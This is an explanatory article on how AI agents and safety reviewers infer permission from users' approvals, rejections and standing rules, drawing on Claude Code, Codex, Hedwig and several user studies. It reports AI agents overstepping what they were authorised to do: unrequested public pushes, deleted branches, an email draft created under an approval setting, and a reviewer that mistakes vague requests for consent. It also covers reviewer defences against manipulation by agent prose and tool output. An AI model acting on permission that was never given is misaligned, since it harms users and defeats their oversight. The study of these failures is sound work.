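# Learning User Preferences from Approvals and Rejections: How AI Systems Can Infer Permission That Was Never Given

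## What an approve or reject response tells an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act for a user, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or filling in forms. Some of these actions do lasting damage when they go wrong, so many agents show a permission prompt before the riskier ones, which asks the user to approve or reject that one action. Some systems also use the answer to decide what the agent may do later without asking. But a user can approve an action out of habit, in a hurry or by accident, and a system that learns from that approval may act on a permission the user never meant to give.

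Suppose a developer uses a coding agent on a company's private project. Whenever the agent finishes a piece of work, it asks to run `git push`, which sends saved changes from the developer's computer to a shared server. Over a few weeks, the developer approves all twenty requests, each for the same private repository (the store that holds a project's files and their history). Then, without asking, the agent pushes to a public repository, where anyone can read the code. The developer had never approved or refused such a push.

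The language model inside an agent only produces output, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. A surrounding program then runs the call or holds it back. Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a program that records the pending call with its arguments, pauses, and runs the call only after someone approves it. The guide's sample table for logging these decisions includes the decision, who made it, the time and an optional reason. A system could learn from such a table that the developer approved twenty pushes, but not whether the developer read the prompts or whether the destination affected the answer.

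### Preference, consent and rules

A click can mean that the user likes the result, consents to this one action, or is setting a rule for later actions. The first reading doesn't fit a permission prompt well, because the user answers before the action, when there is no result to like. Consent is the most literal reading, meaning that the user allows these changes to go to this server now. Reading the click as a rule adds an assumption about later actions, which the prompt may not have mentioned.

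These readings depend on a difference between preference and permission. A preference is what the user wants to happen, whether or not they have said so. A permission is what the user has authorised the agent to do, and it can be wider or narrower than what they want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, report a case where it was wider. A developer gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permission allowed but the developer had not wanted.

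A user can also want an action that they have no authority to permit. The developer in the push example might want the code made public but have no authority to publish an employer's work. An AI system that predicted the developer's wishes perfectly would still lack that authority. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, make a similar point about customer service agents. Such an agent serves many people with conflicting goals, and if any one person's intent could set its permissions, that person could use it to do harm.

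Preferences become riskier once software stores them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, asks which tasks, tools and periods a stored preference may apply to, and whether it is still advisory or has "hardened into an executable default". A note that this developer likes finished work pushed promptly is harmless as advice about timing, but risky if the agent treats it as authority to push anywhere. The survey also finds that current tests of preference-following reward agents for sticking closely to stored preferences, and that none rewards them for correctly declining to apply an old one.

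### Three routes from a click to later behaviour

A response affects later requests most directly through a standing rule, a stored decision that settles them without a new prompt. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the prompt for a terminal command usually offers a plain yes, a no, and an option that begins "Yes, and don't ask again for", followed by a pattern. In Anthropic's example, the agent wants to run the test command `npm test` and the pattern is `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any text. Choosing that option saves a rule in a file inside the project that applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository.

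A rule of the same form for pushes, `git push *`, would match pushes to both the private server and a public one, because the asterisk can stand for any destination. Even a rule that matches only the bare command `git push` can allow code to be sent somewhere new, because Git looks up the destination in the project's settings, which someone may later edit. A single "don't ask again" is enough to create a rule of this kind, while plain approvals don't create one even after twenty of them.

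Anthropic limits what a hurried click can grant. Claude Code offers the lasting option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow, and an approval of file edits expires when the session ends. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mechanism. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, when a user adds a command to the allow list, Codex writes a rule to the user's settings so that future runs can skip the prompt. Codex may also propose a rule that matches every command starting with certain words, and OpenAI tells users to check those words carefully before accepting.

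Other systems infer permission from the user's past answers, without waiting for the user to choose a rule. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent with a permission predictor, a model that uses past decisions to guess whether the developer would approve a new action. In their illustration, five approvals on a minor file make the agent more likely to change that file again without asking, while three denials on a more sensitive file make it more likely to ask first. The agent also stores written corrections and adds the relevant ones to the model's later instructions. An action that needed approval in the first week may go ahead silently in the fourth. In a system like this, the twenty plain approvals do count, and whether the next push needs approval depends on whether the software treats a public server as similar to a private one.

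The remaining route is training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, on which suggestions people accept and reject. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar loop for Cursor's agent model in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects users' responses, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The researchers say the training objective is noisy and needs large batches of data to make any progress.

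Signals like these contain useful information. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used stretches of agent work labelled positive, neutral or negative to train a model to favour the positive kind and move away from the negative. Success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, rose from 54.2% with ordinary training to 59.8%. This shows that the agent finished more tasks, but not whether it kept to what its users had authorised. The same team argues that every such signal is only a proxy for what people intend, and that training widens the gap between the two. Cursor's signals also come largely from suggestions and edits that the user has already seen, whereas a permission prompt is about something that hasn't happened yet.

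The routes differ in how easily a user can undo a mistake. A developer can open a rules file and delete a line, and Hedwig's users can inspect and revoke what it has inferred. Users can't do this with trained weights, and a new version of the model reaches everyone who uses it. If a company trained an agent on approved pushes, one developer's approvals could make the agent slightly more likely to push code for other users.

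### How the signal can mislead

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about their permission decisions and then surveyed 115. Most of the cases below come from their interviews. The misclick comes from Anthropic's documentation, and the over-wide rejection is a variation on the push example.

- Habituation, the decline in attention that comes from seeing similar prompts repeatedly. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then kept seeing similar requests and stopped caring.
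- Convenience. Another felt that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool, and sometimes bypassed the prompts altogether.
- Time pressure. An interviewee in a rush to deliver something often approves requests without much thought.
- A misclick. In older versions of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and threw the comment away; Anthropic has since changed the key so that it only closes the comment field.
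- Misunderstanding the prompt. An interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another.
- Deference to the agent. Two interviewees pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times, so their approval partly repeats the agent's own judgement.
- A rejection read too widely. The developer refuses a push because the tests are still running, and the agent stops proposing pushes at all.
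- A rejection read too narrowly. An interviewee refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session; the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new path respected the refusals.

These are volunteers' recollections, so they show that such things happen but not how often. They still make a count of approvals ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its prompts, but that figure doesn't separate considered approvals from those given out of fatigue. The researchers conclude that permission systems should avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

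Claude Code users can clarify a single yes or no by attaching a comment, and Anthropic explains that the model receives a comment on a refusal as the reason for it. The options that approve an action for the whole session or save a rule take no comment, so the developer can qualify one push ("this branch only") but not the broadest permission on the screen.

Instructions given in conversation can also be lost. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this reviewer blocks pushes if the user has said "don't push". But Claude Code does not store the instruction as a rule. The reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, and the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. By contrast, a permission saved with "don't ask again" stays in its file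 until someone removes it.

### The choices users have now

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. For the commercial agents, they set up new accounts, granted a few permissions, asked the agents to do tasks under each available setting, and then revoked access to check whether that worked.

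| Agent | Choices for the user | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts for access to a folder, or to delete files in it | New sessions started without old permissions, but reopened sessions kept them, and users had no way within the app to revoke them |
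| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve or deny each action as it comes up | Users could not approve in advance or turn the prompts off |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for the remote browser it controls | The agent opened Gmail freely, which needs permission in chat mode |
| Codex | Prompts, with optional review by a model | The review was off by default; once on, it covered every tool in the session |

The email draft is the most relevant case for what a click means. The user had chosen the setting that is supposed to make the software ask first, but the software marked the request as needing no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but they reproduced the behaviour on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic in July. All five products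 are closed-source and change quickly, so the table describes them only as of early summer.

They complain more broadly that commercial agents drive people to one of two extremes: constant prompts or an automatic reviewer they have little control over. Claude Code, which was not among the five, has since moved toward the reviewer by making auto mode the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode blocks pushes that would send secrets or personal data to a repository known to be public, but it lets the agent push to the repository it is working in without a prompt, so the developer's twenty clicks may never happen.

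The research proposals require less work from users. Twelve of the 21 make permissions easier to set: six accept rules in ordinary language, five predict the rules from the task and its context, and one predicts them from a limited set of the user's past choices. But only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others update their rules whenever the user allows or denies an action, and the user can't prevent or reverse the update. Michael and Roesner object that these two assume a single decision holds for all future circumstances, which is the same mistake that led to the public push.

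There are four views on how an AI system should use approvals and rejections. The first is that past decisions predict future permission, so an agent can learn when to stop asking, as Shukla and colleagues' Hedwig agent does. The second is that a model should judge what the user intends instead of copying their past decisions, which is roughly the idea behind auto mode. The third, stricter view is that an approval covers only what the user was shown. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) accordingly allows an agent to reuse an approval only while the new action stays within the scope of the original decision. The fourth is that users should write the rules themselves, which Yan (2026) tested in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* These views differ on whether repeated approvals show preference or habit, how much can be inferred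 from an unreliable record, what a rejection rules out, and what happens when a system trains on approvals it can influence.

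## The view that past decisions predict future permission

People who hold this view start from the problem that an agent that stops before every risky step asks more questions than its user can answer carefully. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with its own coding agent in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, add that older ways of asking for permission don't suit agents. A phone app can list the data it needs when the user installs it, but an agent works out what it needs during the task. An agent may also need more than the handful of things an app asks for. To book one flight, it may need a name, a date of birth, a passport number and a credit card, and a prompt for each would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

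The proposed remedy is to let software learn from a user's past answers. That can work only if people's answers follow patterns, and there is good evidence that they do.

The idea is older than AI agents. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 131 people whose Android phones ran modified software. About once a day, participants answered a prompt about whether they would have allowed an app's recent request for data such as their location or text messages. Newer Android versions prompted users once for each app and type of data, then reused the answer. That policy would have matched about 85% of participants' later answers. A model that also used what was on the screen and how often the user had refused similar requests reached 96.8% after 12 prompts. Prediction was easier because just over half of the participants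 (53%) allowed or denied nearly everything, whatever the circumstances, and because the answers had no effect on the phone, so a refusal never broke an app.

### What people let an agent share

Wu and colleagues applied the idea to decisions about what data AI agents may share. They recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read invented scenarios in which the assistant would share particular data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. They chose from four answers: "Yes, always share", "Yes, but ask me next time", "No, but ask me next time" and "No, never share". Each person answered 20 such questions, from a pool of 65 that covered eight areas of life. In five of the 20, the researchers deliberately included data that the task didn't need. They also warned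 participants throughout that the agent or its tools might collect too much data.

The answers depended heavily on the area. Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of financial ones. Many people were consistent within an area. For entertainment and smart-home devices, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or denied everything, compared with only 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel.

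Participants' answers were also similar. Among pairs who had answered the same requests, 69.7% agreed on at least 60% of the data types. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most answers were some kind of yes. Two people who each said yes to a random 80% of requests would still agree about two-thirds of the time.

The area alone is also too coarse a guide. For travel tasks, participants chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests that involved their calendar but only 17.8% of those that involved their cloud drive. The researchers attribute the gap to the passport scans and visa records in the drive in these scenarios. A system that learned "this user shares travel data" from the calendar answers would wrongly infer permission to share the passport scans, much as a system that learned "this developer approves pushes" would wrongly infer permission to push to the public repository.

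Participants overshared far more than they undershared, and 97% shared something the task didn't need at least once. In separate questions, Wu and colleagues asked them which data they thought each task required. Participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they recognized that it wasn't. But the agent's mistakes made some participants more careful. The share who never chose "always share" was 17.2% on questions without unnecessary data and 25.6% on questions with it.

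The participants overshared in an 18-minute survey that opened with questions about privacy and did not transfer any real data. If anything, that setting should have made them more careful than they would be with a real agent during a working day.

### Predicting the answer

Wu and colleagues' permission predictor draws on the user's own history and on people with a similar history. To use the user's own history, the researchers prompt a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025) to act as a permission assistant. They describe the user, including age range, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy, and list the user's past decisions, each with the request, the tool, the type of data and the answer. The model returns "allow" or "deny" for a new request, with a confidence score.

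To draw on the decisions of similar people, the predictor uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many product recommendations. The software represents every user and every request as a list of numbers. It repeatedly averages each user's numbers with those of the requests the user has answered, and each request's numbers with those of the users who have answered it. To score a new pairing of user and request, it multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If two people have answered ten requests the same way and one then allows an eleventh, the other's score for that request goes up.

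The combined version adds the collaborative filter's most confident predictions, about 35% of the total, to the language model's prompt as extra examples. Adding all of them made the results worse. Accuracy was 84.4% with the user's own history alone, 83.3% with data from similar users alone, and 85.1% with both. The combination made a larger difference to the false-positive rate, the share of "never" answers wrongly predicted as permission, which fell from 17.9% with the user's own history alone to 15.2%.

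| What the combined predictor had to go on | Requests it decided | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past decisions by this user | All | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| Decisions from 1–4 past tasks | All | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| Decisions from 4–16 past tasks | All | 85.1% | 15.2% |
| The same, but deciding only when confident | 25.9% | 94.4% | Not reported |

Of the 7,563 answers in this test, 5,244 were "always share". A program that allowed everything would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the predictor with no history, but it would also have allowed every request that users had refused. A few past decisions raise the predictor's accuracy well above that baseline. Even in its strongest form, though, it granted roughly 350 of the 2,319 requests that users had answered with "never".

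Accuracy also varied widely between users. The predictor was right every time for 12.7% of them, but averaged 69.7% for the worst-served fifth. For one person it did no better than chance, at 49%. This user was generally happy to share data about travel, health and the home, but not about money, shopping or social life. The researchers think the predictor applied the pattern from one group of topics to the other.

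A study of shopping agents similarly found that a person's own past answers predict permission better than other people's do. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to answer as an assigned shopper and choose the furthest step they would let an agent take alone: don't buy, confirm first or buy automatically. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own answers predicted when that person would allow an automatic purchase, with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Models trained on other people's answers did much worse.

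But a person's pattern didn't carry over from one kind of purchase to another. Only one participant, a member of the research team, judged all 270 cases. A model trained on that person's judgments about clothes and tested on hotels, or the reverse, scored 0.31 to 0.32, about the same as guessing among the three options. Within a single domain, the score was 0.83 to 0.91. Shimizu and colleagues never showed anyone the same case twice, so they can't say how stable these judgments are.

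Permissions are even harder to predict for new users. In *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) used Wu and colleagues' data to predict the answers of 51 people from background information alone. Their predictor, PATH, multiplies the probability for each action by the probabilities for everything the action depends on. It therefore can't predict that a user will let an agent place an order but not use the credit card needed to pay for it. PATH had a 68% chance of ranking a permission that someone had granted above one they hadn't, where guessing would give 50%. This figure isn't directly comparable with 85.1%, partly because Cui and colleagues counted both "ask me next time" answers as permission not granted, but it fits the earlier result that a predictor performs rather poorly without the user's own answers.

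### How Hedwig decides when to ask

Wu and colleagues tested their predictor on stored answers, while Hedwig, a coding agent that Shukla and colleagues presented in May 2026, acts on its predictions. Shukla's team first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected came up.

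Before acting, Hedwig checks the hard constraints, which no number of approvals can loosen. In the researchers' demonstration, the developer types "never write to files under config/prod/", and Hedwig turns this into a constraint that ordinary program code enforces, whatever the language model decides. A softer request, to reuse existing code where possible, becomes only guidance for the model. Hedwig shows the developer how it has classified each rule and saves the rule only after the developer confirms.

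If no constraint settles the matter, the permission predictor scores the action using 13 numbers, called features. These include the size of the change, how much else it could affect, how risky that type of change tends to be, whether it touches security-related files, how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions, and the language model's stated confidence.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, combines the features into a score. Each feature x has a weight w, and the program adds up the products:

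z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

Here b is a constant. The program then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The researchers chose the initial weights by judgement, and each decision by the developer adjusts them. In the usual form of this method, each weight changes by η(y − p)x, where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and η sets the size of the step. When p, the predicted probability of approval, is high, an approval changes the weights very little but a refusal changes them a lot. Hedwig keeps separate weights for each repository and never includes them in the language model's input.

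In the demonstration, the score leads to one of three outcomes:

- Above 0.90, the action goes ahead and appears only in the summary at the end of the session.
- Between 0.20 and 0.90, the action goes ahead and Hedwig flags it for the developer to inspect afterwards.
- Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks.

The middle band is very wide. If the score is a fair estimate of the chance of approval, the developer would probably refuse an action scored at 0.25, but it goes ahead anyway. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a wrong action does compared with an interruption. A bad edit to a local file is easy to undo and a push to a public server may not be, but Hedwig doesn't yet use reversibility as a sign of risk.

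A developer can revoke only part of the trust Hedwig has learned. In the researchers' example, the developer revokes trust for changes to an API, the part of a program that other programs rely on. Hedwig then asks before every later API change, regardless of past approvals, and keeps the rest of what it has learned.

### Hedwig's test

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two invented developers. The "cautious" one refused all changes to APIs, data models and configuration, and the "permissive" one approved 19 of 20 decisions. They trained the predictor on 20 decisions from each developer, replayed three times. Hedwig then did two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total. For comparison, they gave Claude Code the same tasks, with each developer's preferences written in an instruction file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which of the 11 changes each developer would want to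 be asked about.

| Agent | Developer | Times it asked | Required check-ins caught | Unneeded check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | Cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Hedwig | Permissive | 4 | None required | 4 |
| Claude Code with instructions | Cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Claude Code with instructions | Permissive | 0 | None required | 0 |

Claude Code missed two changes that its instructions explicitly told it to ask about. The count excludes Claude Code's built-in permission prompts, which appear regardless of the developer's preferences. Hedwig's learned predictor therefore did better with the cautious developer than written instructions that the model could overlook. It did worse with the permissive developer, because all four of its questions were unnecessary. The researchers say this was partly by design, since Hedwig keeps some checks on structural changes even for a developer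 who approves nearly everything.

The test is very small, as Shukla and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each condition once, so the difference between six check-ins and four could be chance. Hedwig started with 60 training decisions and Claude Code with none. The tasks were routine, a different judge might have labelled the changes differently, and no formal user study has followed. The biggest gap for the question of permission is that the invented developers answered according to fixed rules and never got tired or approved anything without reading it.

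### Agreement with answers is not agreement with wishes

Both systems learn from people's answers and are scored on how well they match them. Wu and colleagues counted only "always share" and "never share" as correct answers and dropped the two that said "ask me next time". On average, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so more than half of the answers were dropped, and in those the users had asked to keep deciding for themselves. The 85.1% therefore measures the predictor only on requests where the user had already settled on a lasting answer.

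Even a lasting answer can be a mistake. Among participants who wrongly thought that a piece of data was necessary, 30.2% of answers were "always share". A predictor that learned from such an answer and shared the data next time would count as accurate, but it would have made a false grant, because on reflection the user had no reason to share. Hedwig's update rule has the same problem, because y is 1 whether the developer studied the change for five minutes or pressed the key without looking.

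Personalisation can make an AI system's permission decisions less safe. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared language models' decisions with 14,682 permission decisions by smartphone users. The models matched the majority's decision in up to 86% of cases. When the researchers gave a model a user's own privacy statement, it agreed more often with that user's decisions. But following the statement strictly could lead to less safe outcomes, because users tend to grant too much access.

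The record of past decisions is also incomplete. Cui and colleagues prove a limit on their predictor's error that has two parts. The first can shrink as more people contribute answers. The second is the gap between how often people grant permission in the cases they have answered and how often they would grant it in all cases, and collecting more answers in the same way doesn't close it. The proof also assumes that every action has some chance of coming up for an answer, so it doesn't cover a kind of push that nobody has ever been asked about.

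*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites an earlier system, Janus, whose permission assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always fit a later one.

Hedwig also has a weakness in how it interprets a high approval rate. Separately from the 13 features, if a developer has approved at least 90% of decisions, Hedwig takes this to mean that they prefer fewer check-ins and stops requesting approval for low-risk plans. Yet Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The two agents request approval for somewhat different things, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if a developer had a 97% chance of approving each request, independently of the others, they would have about a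 98% chance of reaching a 90% approval rate over 20 decisions.

We learn little about a developer from a threshold that nearly everyone passes, and it reduces the checks on careless reviewers as well as careful ones. Shukla and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent decisions, which would help when a developer's preferences change, but not when the recent approvals are the careless ones.

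### How defenders of prediction reply

Defenders can reply that a predictor could decide only when it is confident and leave the rest to the user. Wu and colleagues' predictor was right 94.4% of the time when it acted only on its most confident predictions. They suggest setting the required confidence separately for each user or area of life, and leaving out types of data on which people disagree. On the most sensitive data, most of the predictor's errors were already refusals, which are safer than sharing without permission. For payment details, it refused 87.5% of the requests that users had answered with "always share".

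This is a good reply to the objection that predictors guess. But it loses much of the benefit, since users would still have to answer about three-quarters of the requests. It also doesn't address habit, because confidence measures how predictable an answer is, and people who approve everything are very predictable. In the smartphone study, Wijesekera and colleagues found low-confidence predictions for only 10 of the 131 users, and none of those 10 allowed or denied nearly everything. Some of the users who did may have had a firm preference and others may have answered without thinking, but the model's confidence would have been high for both.

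Hard limits do protect against habit. If the developer in the push example had written "never push to a public repository", no number of approved pushes would have overridden it. But the user has to foresee the danger, and learning from past decisions is appealing because it covers cases for which nobody has written a rule.

Defenders also propose showing users what the system has learned. How much this helps depends on how it is shown. Hedwig can display its weights, but these are hard to interpret, even in the researchers' own results. The researchers say that increasing a weight pushes the system toward automatic approval. Yet the weight for risky types of change rose for the cautious developer and fell for the permissive one, the opposite of what one would expect, and the researchers don't explain why.

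Shimizu and colleagues made each person's learned pattern easier to read by turning it into a short list of plain rules, such as confirming first when an item can't be returned. They then added the list to a shopping agent's instructions. Across 16 models, the share of unauthorised cases in which the agent bought anyway fell by 35 percentage points on average. The researchers drew the rules from the same cases they used for the test, so the result shows that agents can follow such a list, but not that the list would suit new purchases. Still, a user could read the list and delete any wrong rules.

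The last safeguard is revocation, which works only after the user has noticed a problem. Hedwig makes problems easier to notice by reporting its silent approvals at the end of each session. That is soon enough for an edit to a local file, but a push to a public repository will already have exposed the code.

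## The view that a model should judge intent instead of copying clicks

Hedwig learns as much from a click the developer made without looking as from a careful one. Supporters of a different approach conclude that software shouldn't learn permission from clicks at all. They would have a reviewer model check whether the user's own words authorise each action. If the developer in the push example had asked only for a bug fix, twenty approved pushes to a private server would not count as an instruction to publish the code.

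The case for this view starts with how little attention people seem to pay to permission prompts. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of them, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This shows that users often say no when they have something substantial to read. It doesn't prove that they approve prompts carelessly, because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

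Users' standing rules are a poor guide too. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some terminal commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any code in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A predictor trained on such rules would learn to predict that the user allows nearly everything.

### How auto mode reviews an action

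Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, applies this view. Anthropic had kept a log of incidents in which its agents went too far while trying to help. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server. Another tried to change the structure of a live database.

In auto mode, each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A matching rule can block the action, force a prompt or let the action through.
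2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code allows the agent to read files and to edit most files inside the project. Version control lets the user inspect those edits later.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most terminal commands and network requests.

Claude Code suspends the broadest standing rules while auto mode is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. It keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for `npm test`. Anthropic describes only rules that allow arbitrary code as broad, so a saved `git push *` rule would probably stay in force. A push to the public repository could then happen without review. Users can prevent this with a setting that suspends all their allow rules for terminal commands.

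The reviewer works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run at once. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasons step by step and gives a final decision. Running the slower check only on flagged actions saves computation.

Auto mode has changed since October. According to Anthropic's current documentation, newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic is also moving the checks onto its own servers. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. Since November 6, in some sessions that send no usage data, Claude Code asks the user or refuses when the server can't check an action, instead of falling back on its built-in reviewer.

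### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user "implicitly approved it earlier". Claude Code's own requests to the reviewer also leave out the results of tool calls, mainly because a web page or file might contain text designed to manipulate the reviewer.

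Anthropic tested the reviewer with other inputs. It did worse on real cases of overreach when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The user's words therefore let the reviewer approve legitimate work, but they also lead it to approve some actions it would otherwise have stopped.

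Leaving out tool results can hide information the reviewer needs. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. A bare `git push` also doesn't show where the commits will go.

Anthropic says the reviewer now checks whether a push is going somewhere public, private or trusted. But it doesn't block a push just because the repository's visibility is unknown. It treats destinations as trusted if they were in the project's settings when the session began, but not if the agent added or changed them during the session. If the public repository was already in the settings, the outcome would depend on whether the reviewer identified the repository as public and the code as confidential.

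### When a request counts as permission

The reviewer's instructions separate what the user asked for from what the agent chose to do. Anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, since the job might belong to someone else.

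Some blocks are absolute, and the user can lift the others only by describing the action directly. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does. According to the current documentation on permission modes, "you can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval given in conversation covers only one action unless the user says it should stand. On paper, this is much stricter than Hedwig, where every approval makes the next similar action easier.

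### Why the reviewer still misreads consent

In March, Anthropic published results from testing auto mode on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work and 52 real cases of overreach. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

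Much of both results comes from the slower second check. On its own, the fast filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreach. The second check released nearly all the harmless actions the filter had stopped, but also some of the harmful ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes) but hadn't mentioned force-pushing. In another, the reviewer took the user's earlier approval of a similar action to cover the new one. Anthropic describes the reviewer as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether it covers everything the action would affect.

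Here the reviewer makes the same mistake as in the push example. Replacing clicks with words removes the problem of inattentive clicking, but someone still has to decide how far a vague request or an old approval extends. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Given the 17% miss rate, the company concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, but calls it a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off.

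### Harm in flagged sessions

Most users fall between those two groups, so ordinary manual approval is the more useful comparison. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

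Harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode would look safer without preventing anything. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and people who followed that advice would have used manual mode for their riskiest work, where a mistake was more likely to reach level 7.

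The grading may also favour auto mode. To count unrequested harms, the grader had to judge whether the user had asked for each one, and the reviewer often gets that judgement wrong. When the reviewer allows a harmful action because it treats a vague request as consent, a grading model might make the same mistake and not count the harm. Human graders could have tested for this, but Anthropic doesn't mention any.

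Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The figures are still some evidence that auto mode does no worse than typical clicking, particularly alongside the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer did. But the figures don't give a reliable estimate of how much harm auto mode prevents.

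### Outside tests with ambiguous requests

When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests that situation with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. Each request makes the general aim clear but leaves out something important, such as which items the agent may touch.

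Auto mode missed 81.0% of the overreaching actions, partly because 36.8% of all actions never reached the reviewer. The agents often had no working command for a task, so they edited the project's files to get the same effect, and auto mode allows such edits without review. Even among the 160 actions the reviewer checked, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

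Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous tasks on purpose. Their benchmark shows how the reviewer behaves when the user's instructions don't make clear what is allowed. Neither their figure nor Anthropic's estimates how often the reviewer fails in everyday use.

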